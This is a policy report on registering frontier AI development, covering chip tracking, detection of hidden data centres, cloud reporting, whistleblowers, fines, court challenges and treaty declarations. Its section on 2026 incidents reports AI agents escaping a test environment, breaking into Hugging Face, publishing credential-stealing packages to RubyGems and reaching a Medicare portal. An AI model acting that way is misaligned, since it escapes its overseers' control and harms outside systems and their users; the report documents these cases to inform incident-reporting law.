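In the high-tech version, the chip exchanges messages with servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come by fibre from more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply reveals little about the chip's location, because anyone can delay a message. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so someone who extracts the key could answer from another country. Scher and Thiergart expected chips that could resist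 a hostile state to take at least two more years.

Nvidia is already building a version of the location check for its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The method can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply.

### Sampling a chip ledger

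Officials don't have to find every chip on a ledger to learn whether many are missing. Suppose the ledger lists a million chips and smugglers have diverted 2% of them, or 20,000. Officials choose 150 serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips. Each choice has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is still in place, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

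The answer would be almost the same for a ledger of ten million chips, because it depends on the share of chips missing. If smugglers had diverted only 1,000 of the original one million chips, or 0.1%, the same sample would have about a 14% chance of finding one missing. Officials would need to ask for about 3,000 chips to raise that chance to 95%.

This weakness is tolerable in a frontier registry because 1,000 diverted chips, at the speed used above, would take about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A group of 20,000 would take about five months.

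Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security create such a ledger and request chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, which leaves little time to fetch it from another country. The burden on owners looks small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 data-centre chips, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, which would be 4,500 a year in a fleet of a million. The embassies would have more to do, since they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

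Owners may show inspectors fake hardware. A 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro alleges that they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after shipping the working ones to China. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) warns that calculations like the one above give only the chance of selecting a bad item, which inspectors must still recognise. If owners replaced every diverted chip with a fake and inspectors spotted only half of the fakes they checked, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to about 78%. Inspectors should therefore switch the chip on and check its cryptographic key as well as reading the label.

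Sampling can also expose undeclared work on chips that are where they should be, if each chip keeps a record of what it ran. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would need to sample. A developer that used half as many chips for a training run would halve the chance that any one sampled chip was among them, but the run would take twice as long, so inspectors would have about twice as many rounds of sampling.

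Inspectors who check a sample of the chips on a ledger cannot find chips that were never recorded. If a factory sold 20,000 chips off the books, inspectors could ask to see every chip on the list and find them all in place. To detect the unrecorded chips, they would have to compare the ledger with what the factories made. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

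### Buildings and electricity

A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. To do this, it usually needs large cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of its size, about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

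*How to Catch a GPU* cites a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In one test, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The 10 MW limit is rough because the test included so few small sites, but small sites are also physically harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A 1 MW site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

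A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so training a frontier model quickly at a single site takes more chips. Satellites are reasonably good at finding such a site if nobody has disguised it. But according to the paper, nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Unreported AI training would be easiest to hide in ordinary industrial buildings, where deliveries and staff arriving for work don't attract attention. Old mines would be harder to use, and underwater sites harder still. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a developer could in principle train on 100,000 H100-class chips under the sea, but that the hands-on repairs such training runs now need would be extremely difficult there.

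Electricity records can help officials find data centres in buildings that look ordinary from above. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines and large cold stores also have steady loads, so officials would still need to ask what a site is used for. A regulator could ask utilities for every customer with a steady load above 10 MW and cross off the ones it recognised. This should be manageable, since researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size, though they thought they had probably missed some.

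A developer can avoid the utility's notice by generating its own power or by taking over a site that already uses a lot. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. That seems excessive for a domestic registry, which could instead contact any smelter that stopped buying aluminium ore but kept its power contract.

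### Cloud accounts

A developer that rents chips doesn't need its own building, but its cloud provider has billing records for it. Under the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the provider would use these records to calculate each large customer's total compute and report it twice a year.

Customers could evade this by using several providers. The 10^26 FLOP run in the last section took about 69 million chip-hours. If each provider had to report customers who used more than 5 million, a developer could buy 3.5 million from each of 20 providers without being reported. To detect this, providers would need to share data, as American banks do to detect fraud. They would also need to know who owns each customer, because a developer could use 20 shell companies to open separate accounts with a single provider.

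Customer checks, known in banking as "know your customer", are meant to establish who is renting chips and why. The provider collects the customer's registration number, owners, directors and intended use, then compares them with sanctions lists and company records. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips ought to prompt questions, but a well-funded front company with a plausible business could probably pass.

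American law requires little of this from cloud providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyber-attacks. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which the reporting requirement was based. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export rules did not directly cover access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate that access, was still before Congress.

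One exception is that the Commerce Department can attach conditions on cloud use to a chip export licence. Another is that American companies may need a licence if they know they are helping to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo. A registrar would not learn from either rule that an American start-up had rented enough chips to train a frontier model.

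### Published models and staff

Sometimes an unregistered developer reveals itself by releasing a model. If an unknown company published a model close to the best available, officials could ask how the company had trained it. There might be an innocent explanation, such as that the company distilled or fine-tuned someone else's model with little compute of its own. Developers can also hide who made a model, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it tested GPT-4o on a public ranking site under a false name before announcing it. A model that stays inside the company leaves no public trace.

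A frontier AI project needs experienced researchers, so officials might find an unreported one by noticing that a company has hired many of them or that they have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. A halt in publishing is weaker evidence in AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

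Insiders can tell officials what a project is for, which officials can't learn from electricity records. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that the developer they work for has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

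California's AI whistleblower law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed an undeclared cluster would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law. New York's RAISE Act doesn't appear to have a whistleblower section, so staff there depend on the state's labour law, which also covers former employees and independent contractors. These general laws may be more useful to a registry than California's AI-specific one, because most people who build and maintain data centres don't work in AI safety.

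Paying whistleblowers might encourage more reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. The same percentages would be a weaker incentive under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The largest award for one violation would be $300,000, which may not tempt an engineer who owns valuable shares in the company.

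Baker and colleagues warn that a small, loyal team may keep quiet even when offered a reward. A developer could also stop staff from contacting the authorities. Wasil and colleagues suggest that officials could interview employees regularly, so that no employee has to make the first contact.

### Incidents that went unreported in 2026

A duty to report AI activity is of little use until the developer knows what its models have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed it publicly and to the European Commission's AI Office, but it had not known at first that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says it worked this out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

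Two other incidents came to light later. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Australia only after a delay, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office.

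OpenAI may not have broken European law by staying silent about RubyGems. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and then used it for models too. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most cyber-attacks. The Commission's guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind companies or courts.

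It is also unclear how far the act covers models that a company uses only internally. The main attacker in the Hugging Face incident was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural reason for the report. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

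California's SB 53 has similar gaps. It requires developers to report stolen model weights or loss of control over a model only if death or injury results. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information doesn't show whether OpenAI's internal model met that threshold. LawAI recommends making developers report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. LawAI also recommends applying the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models and requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

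These cases are better evidence of unclear duties than of deliberate concealment. They also suggest that a registrar should take reports from victims, who may notice an attack before the developer does.

### Split, small and secret projects

A developer can make a training run harder to detect by dividing it among several sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needs 100,000 chips uses 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each data centre would draw about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for satellites to detect it reliably. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres. Even if splitting the run raised costs by 30%, a government that wanted to hide a project could afford it.

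However, splitting a run gives officials more chances to find it. If they had only a 10% chance of discovering each site, independently of the others, they would have an 88% chance of discovering at least one of the 20. The developer also has to buy 100,000 chips however the run is split, which is the main reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres. They think searching for data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less determined to hide.

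Small, efficient runs are harder to find because they use fewer chips, which leave fewer traces of every kind. The low end of the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier is a factor of three a year. Even at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later, and its data centre would look like any other commercial building. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden capacity will fail before the other parts of a control system do. A registrar could reasonably claim to know about nearly every very large run in its country, but not about every dangerous model. It would be more honest for the law to state the size above which officials expect the registry to be complete.

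Governments can hide even large projects of their own by keeping inspectors away from military sites and prosecuting anyone who talks. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme this way. An AI programme would be harder to hide completely, because even a classified project would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

A country's own registrar could use those sales records too. If a defence contractor received 50,000 chips and no one had filed an entry for them, the registrar could ask a security-cleared inspector to find out what the chips were for. For a foreign project, the registrar would depend on intelligence agencies, which may withhold what they know to protect a source.

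## Who may see the registry and what makes developers comply

Officials will never find every unreported project, so a registry depends on developers choosing to file. A developer will weigh the drawbacks of filing, which depend largely on who can read its entry, against what the government and the developer's customers could do if it didn't file.

### Three degrees of secrecy

Hadfield would let only the government read the filings, much as tax officials see a company's accounts without publishing them. McKernon and colleagues would also restrict access to approved officials, but anyone could use a public search page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model. By contrast, since January 2026 a California law, AB 2013, has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their own websites. The summary covers twelve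 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted work.

The first two designs are more similar than they appear, because Hadfield also wants business customers to verify a model's registration, which requires some kind of public index.

| Design | Who gains | Who can catch errors | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential file | Officials and developers | Officials, with help from whistleblowers | A great deal, because the file holds every leading developer's secrets |
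| Confidential file with a public index | Customers as well | Outsiders can spot a missing model but not a false figure | The same |
| Public entries | Researchers, journalists and competitors as well | Anyone who knows the subject | Little, but publication itself can do harm |

McKernon and colleagues argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up, partly because it would face less resistance from developers and less public scrutiny. Less resistance would help, but the lack of scrutiny is also the design's main weakness, since no outsider would know if the office never read the entries or left false ones uncorrected.

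Journalists have to do much more work when companies don't have to publish information. IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'* describes a court brief from the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit publisher. After a disclosure rule for pregnancy centres was struck down in 2018, one of the Center's reporters spent more than a year tracing contracts and tax filings to find out how clinics in Florida operated. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that people need information about AI as citizens as well as consumers, and that companies currently control this information.

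Developers tend to write as little as they can in a public entry. An illustrator who suspects that the chatbot Grok was trained on her drawings might find a dataset's source and dates in the developer's summary. But Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that California's AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

Some information is too dangerous to publish. McKernon and colleagues list the location of hardware, the names of people with access to the model, the details of its design, and the results of capability and risk tests, which could show an attacker how to get around the safeguards. Security filings would also help thieves, but the registrar could limit the damage from a break-in by reading the full plans at the company's offices and storing only a security rating and a short description.

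### Redaction and tiered access

A registry can publish part of an entry and withhold the rest, either through redaction, which removes sensitive passages from the public copy, or through tiered access, which lets different readers see different parts. For Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, the public might see its name, developer and registration status. Other agencies and vetted researchers might also see a rounded compute figure and a list of the tests the developer ran. The registrar's staff would see the exact figures and the test results, and only a few security-cleared officials would see how the developer protects the weights. Each tier should be on a separate computer system, because otherwise a single break-in could expose everything.

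Redaction requires someone to judge each claim of secrecy. An Oregon law, HB 4005, requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information for certain drugs to a state department. The department posts the information online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had filed 1,112 reports and made 4,865 trade-secret claims, according to the district court's opinion in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*. The department had not published any of the information they covered. By August 2020, it had not made a final decision on any claim from members of PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association.

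A company that loses nothing by claiming secrecy will probably claim it too often. An AI registry could require a written reason for each claim and let the claim lapse after two years unless the developer renewed it. By then, newer models will usually have replaced the one in the entry, so competitors will care much less about its size.

### Making customers check

McKernon and colleagues want fines for developers that don't register, but they would rely mainly on closing the market to unregistered models. American law already uses customers and employers in this way. Employers can face penalties for knowingly hiring people who may not work in the country, for example, and pharmacies must check that prescriptions for controlled drugs come from licensed practitioners. For AI, the process would have five steps:

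1. The developer files an entry for its model before release.
2. The registrar gives the model a unique identifier and a digital certificate, similar to the one behind the padlock symbol in a web browser.
3. A business that wants to use the model looks up the identifier, or its software checks the certificate.
4. A business that uses an unregistered frontier model faces a fine based on the scale of its use and, if it is a large organisation, on its turnover.
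5. If the government suspends the registration, the check fails and businesses have to stop using the model.

The duty on customers could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give them time to learn about it. McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting members of the public. They expect developers to guarantee registration in their contracts with large clients, such as phone makers and search engines. The clients' lawyers would then do much of the enforcement.

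Customers would only have to check models that qualify for the registry. But the compute figures are secret, so a customer who couldn't find a model in the index wouldn't know whether its developer had broken the law or had trained it just below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expect developers of exempt models to show their clients that the models don't qualify. It would be simpler for the registrar to list exempt models too, if the developer signs a short statement.

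Hadfield suggests that software could check a model's registration each time it calls the model. But if the registry's computers failed, every business that depended on AI might have to stop work. If the software carried on after a failed check, suspending a registration would achieve nothing. Certificates that last a day and renew every hour would mostly avoid both problems, because an outage of a few hours would do no harm and a suspension would take full effect within a day.

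Suspending a model also hurts its customers. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around the model would suddenly need a replacement. Officials may therefore hesitate to suspend a popular model over a late form, and its developer will know that. The law could let officials ban new sales first and reserve an immediate shutdown for emergencies. Hadfield gives the example of one developer disclosing a dangerous capability that other developers haven't yet tested for.

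### Open weights, foreign developers and internal use

The duty on customers works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. A downloaded copy keeps working after a suspension. A business could check the registration when it downloads the weights, but it might never hear about a later suspension. If someone fine-tunes the model and renames it, customers may not know which identifier to look up.

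Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check open-weight models they run themselves, and says these models are considerably smaller than GPT-4. The size claim is doubtful if size means training compute, since Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. A legislature could at least require companies that host open-weight models for others to check them, since many businesses rent access to these models instead of buying the hardware.

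For foreign developers, the duty on customers may work better than fining the developer. A regulator can't easily collect money from a company with no office or assets in the country, but it can fine that company's customers there. This gives the United States or the European Union considerable leverage. A small country has much less, because a developer might leave its market. The duty doesn't affect a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country, however advanced its models are.

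When a developer uses a model only internally, there is no customer to check that it is registered. The customer's duty to check would therefore have given Heron's developer no reason to report anything between July and October, while Heron was writing code for its successor. A legislature could make suppliers check instead, by forbidding cloud companies to rent out enough chips for a frontier training run unless the client showed a registration. A developer with its own data centre would avoid this check, so the government would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers and fines.

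### What a fine is worth

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that the penalty for a deceptive filing include at least removal from the registry. McKernon and colleagues add fines, which could be a daily sum or a share of the developer's annual turnover. The laws described earlier include both kinds of fine, along with fixed maximums.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act's safety rules and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

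A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. The table shows how long it would take that developer to bring in the amount of each penalty.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, disclosure statement a full year late, at $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 10 minutes |
| California, maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York, maximum for a repeated violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
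| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 11 days |
| 30-day suspension of a model that brings in half of revenue | about $820 million in lost sales | 15 days |

The estimated loss from a suspension is approximate, because the developer would save the cost of running the model for a month but would permanently lose some customers to competitors.

A fine also has to be likely. A developer that cares only about money will file when

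chance of getting caught × fine > gain from not filing.

If this developer thought keeping a model secret was worth $50 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't change its mind even if officials were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine would be enough if the chance of getting caught was above about 8%. A court might count several violations, and a large company also worries about its reputation, so the state fines probably deter more than this calculation implies, but they still look too small to stop a developer from deliberately hiding something valuable.

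A fine based on a share of turnover has the same weakness as a revenue threshold, since a start-up without sales would pay nothing. The EU's alternative of €15 million solves that problem. Daily penalties suit late filings because the total grows with the delay, but New York would have to charge about $1.6 million a day for a year to match the EU's maximum.

To show that large fines are realistic, McKernon and colleagues cite the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, which was 4.6% of its turnover. However, Pfizer's offence was much more serious than failing to file a form. A court might well find a penalty of that size disproportionate for a late registration, though not for a false entry about a dangerous model.

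### When nobody enforces the duty

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, normally within a year of finishing the main data collection. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (The Lancet, 2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and at any time for 2,686 (64%), and compliance was not improving.

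The government could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it hadn't fined anyone. The researchers thought this lack of enforcement was the likely reason for the poor compliance. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Frontier developers are rich companies with plenty of lawyers, so they would probably file more reliably than the average trial sponsor.

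New York City's law on hiring algorithms had much less visible effect. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools to publish a yearly bias audit and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

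Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything, so these figures aren't compliance rates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decision-making, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be breaking it. The researchers call this "null compliance".

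The city did little to find out which. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

An AI registry could avoid null compliance by requiring every company above a certain size to file, even if only to declare that it has no reportable models. Not filing would then break the law, and a false declaration would be easier to punish than a private judgement that the law didn't apply. Outsiders could carry out both studies only because the documents were supposed to be public. They could do similar studies of a confidential registry only if the government published how many filings were due, late and missing.

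### Burden and licensing

Critics worry that paperwork will slow small companies. McKernon and colleagues reply that very few companies would have to register at first, and that regulators should avoid overburdening start-ups if the rules later apply to them. This is convincing for developers as long as the registration threshold stays high. If the threshold falls, the clinical trial results suggest that small filers will struggle, so the registrar should help them complete the form before fining them.

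The duty on customers requires many more businesses to check compliance. A small shop that uses a chatbot does not know how much compute was used to train it. The company that buys access from the developer and sells the chatbot to the shop could check more easily. The law should therefore put the duty on that company and exempt the shop.

Another objection is that registration will lead to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues partly accept this, calling registration "an important foundational step" where policymakers see a need for licences, such as for models that help manage the power grid. But they answer that registration itself wouldn't impose any licensing requirements. McKernon and colleagues say AI safety standards are too immature for licensing.

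Hadfield's later version includes a power of suspension, which makes the registry resemble a licence. A legislature that wanted only disclosure could require the registrar to accept every complete form, allow suspension only for missing or false information, and give developers a quick appeal to a court. Officials would then need a separate law to stop a dangerous model whose developer had filed honestly.

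### Trade secrets

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California over AB 2013 before the law took effect. In its complaint in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), quoted by Simpson, the company calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and says that datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and trade secrets can count as property.

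Drug companies made a similar argument against Oregon's reporting law and lost. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected PhRMA's claim that the law took property whenever the state published a trade secret in the public interest. Judge Carlos Bea, who disagreed with the court on free speech, agreed with it on this claim. He reasoned that companies couldn't expect absolute protection because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long included an exception for the public interest. The case concerned the law as a whole, so a company might still win a challenge to the publication of a particular secret.

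In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered data that Monsanto had submitted to register its pesticides. It held that publishing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not if the company had known that the government might publish it. A registry law should therefore specify from the start which fields the government may publish and when. If the law promises complete secrecy and a later legislature opens the files, the government may have to compensate developers.

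### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the American government's power to make companies disclose information, because it protects the choice not to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that courts use three tests:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this.
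- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than is necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass when courts apply it.

Judges disagree about how far commercial speech extends beyond advertising, and about whether the *Zauderer* test applies when nobody has misled customers. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training disclosure law, while xAI's lawsuit continued. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because customers could use the required summaries to compare AI models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win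 later, but did not think it likely, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

Bernal also rejected xAI's complaint that the phrase "high-level summary" was too vague, because the statute follows it with a precise list of topics. A registry law that listed its fields would have the same protection against vagueness claims.

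xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of its case and mentioned their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate, as Atkins reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

The drug ruling is more helpful for a registry, because Oregon's law requires companies to report to a government department. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) complained that this test would now cover every government requirement to report information about specific products. If that reading is right, a registry of models would have a good chance of being upheld in the western states.

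In the climate case, decided on 9 November, the Ninth Circuit divided California's rules by the kind of information they required. It let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not demand data on emissions by suppliers and customers, or reports on climate-related financial risk, because those reports required subjective predictions, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). One of the three judges would have blocked the emissions rules entirely.

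Most of the fields that McKernon and colleagues propose, such as compute, parameters and test scores, are like a company's report of its own emissions, while an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is more like a climate prediction. Sokhansanj and Arnold also note that the Ninth Circuit blocked a rule requiring online services to report on risks to children, because it made companies "opine" on harmful content.

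The quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk in California and New York fall between the two. They contain predictions, but each company is summarising assessments it has already made, and it submits them to the state in confidence. New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its courts could reach a different answer. The safest form for a registry would have developers report which tests they ran, what the results were and what they did next, and leave officials to judge the danger.

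## How states could exchange national declarations

A government with a working registry would know roughly what frontier AI development is happening in its territory. Other governments want the same information, since a model in one country can break into computers in another, and each government may suspect its rivals of being further ahead than they admit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and gives two more reasons for cooperation: the chip supply chain is global, so no country can easily check compliance alone, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

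### From a registry to a declaration

Suppose a group of states agreed to exchange declarations every March. Each registrar would take the past year's entries, remove what the treaty allows the state to withhold, and add up the rest. The government would then add its own activity, perhaps with only a total for classified work, and send the result to a treaty secretariat or directly to the other governments. Those governments' analysts would compare it with last year's declaration, trade records and their own intelligence, and send back questions. If the treaty allowed it, they could also ask for an inspection.

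Chemical companies already report through a system like this. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must set up a national authority, which passes on what domestic companies report. American companies file with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which later proposed the quarterly AI reports.

A national total doesn't hide much about individual developers in a country that has few of them. If a state with two frontier developers declares 7 × 10^26 FLOP of training in total, the company that used 3 × 10^26 can work out that its rival used 4 × 10^26. Declaring ranges instead of exact totals would help, as would sharing the declarations only with other governments. The registry law would also have to say from the start that officials may send information abroad, or developers might claim compensation, as Monsanto did over its pesticide data.

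Today's registries couldn't supply comparable declarations. China could report how many generative AI services it has approved, the European Commission could report how many models with systemic risk it knows of, and New York could provide a list of companies. A treaty would need a single threshold for declaring models, and each national registry would need a threshold at least that low. If the treaty's threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a country whose registry starts at 10^26 couldn't declare every model the treaty covers.

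### Four older systems

| System | What states declare | How often | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, confidence-building measures | High-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, past weapons work, vaccine plants | Every year | Nobody | A little over half of members file; the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, and plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts | On joining, then every year for industry | International inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles; Syria's declaration was false |
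| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | Amounts and locations of nuclear material | On joining, then monthly when amounts change, with regular stocktaking | International inspectors | Inspectors caught North Korea's false account but missed Iraq's secret programme |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Imports and exports of major weapons | Every year | Nobody, but buyers' and sellers' entries should match | Participation fell by more than half from its peak |

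The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but provides no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, and in 1991 they expanded what the reports cover. A small UN office in Geneva circulates the reports without checking them. For three decades, fewer than half of the members filed in a typical year. Slightly more than half of the nearly 190 members now do. A state that never files faces no penalty. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and put defence and commercial secrets at risk. AI developers would probably make the same two objections.

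The comparison with AI does not hold for size. A biological weapons programme can fit in a building full of ordinary fermenters, so outsiders would find it harder to check than a training run on thousands of traceable chips.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972. It then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

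When the yearly reports began in 1987, the Soviet Union filed them but left out its offensive programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts evaded many of their questions. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed, and Russia's report that year acknowledged offensive work up to March. A three-way agreement on further visits collapsed within a few years, and Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

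A true declaration could also be disbelieved. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that it had continued in secret. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had told the truth.

An honest Soviet report would have admitted to illegal work. If a treaty sets no limits on AI training runs, a state that declares a large one admits to nothing illegal, so it has less reason to lie, although it might still want to hide a military or commercial lead. Once the treaty caps the size of training runs, any state that wants to exceed the cap also has a reason to hide illegal work, as the Soviet Union did. McKernon and colleagues' registry would face the same tension domestically.

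### Declarations with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to an international registry with thresholds. A plant's reporting threshold is 30 tonnes a year for some chemicals and one kilogram a year for one of the more dangerous ones. For many chemicals, companies declare last year's activity and next year's plans. In a normal year, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit more than 200 industrial sites. Declared stockpiles totalled more than 72,000 tonnes worldwide, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

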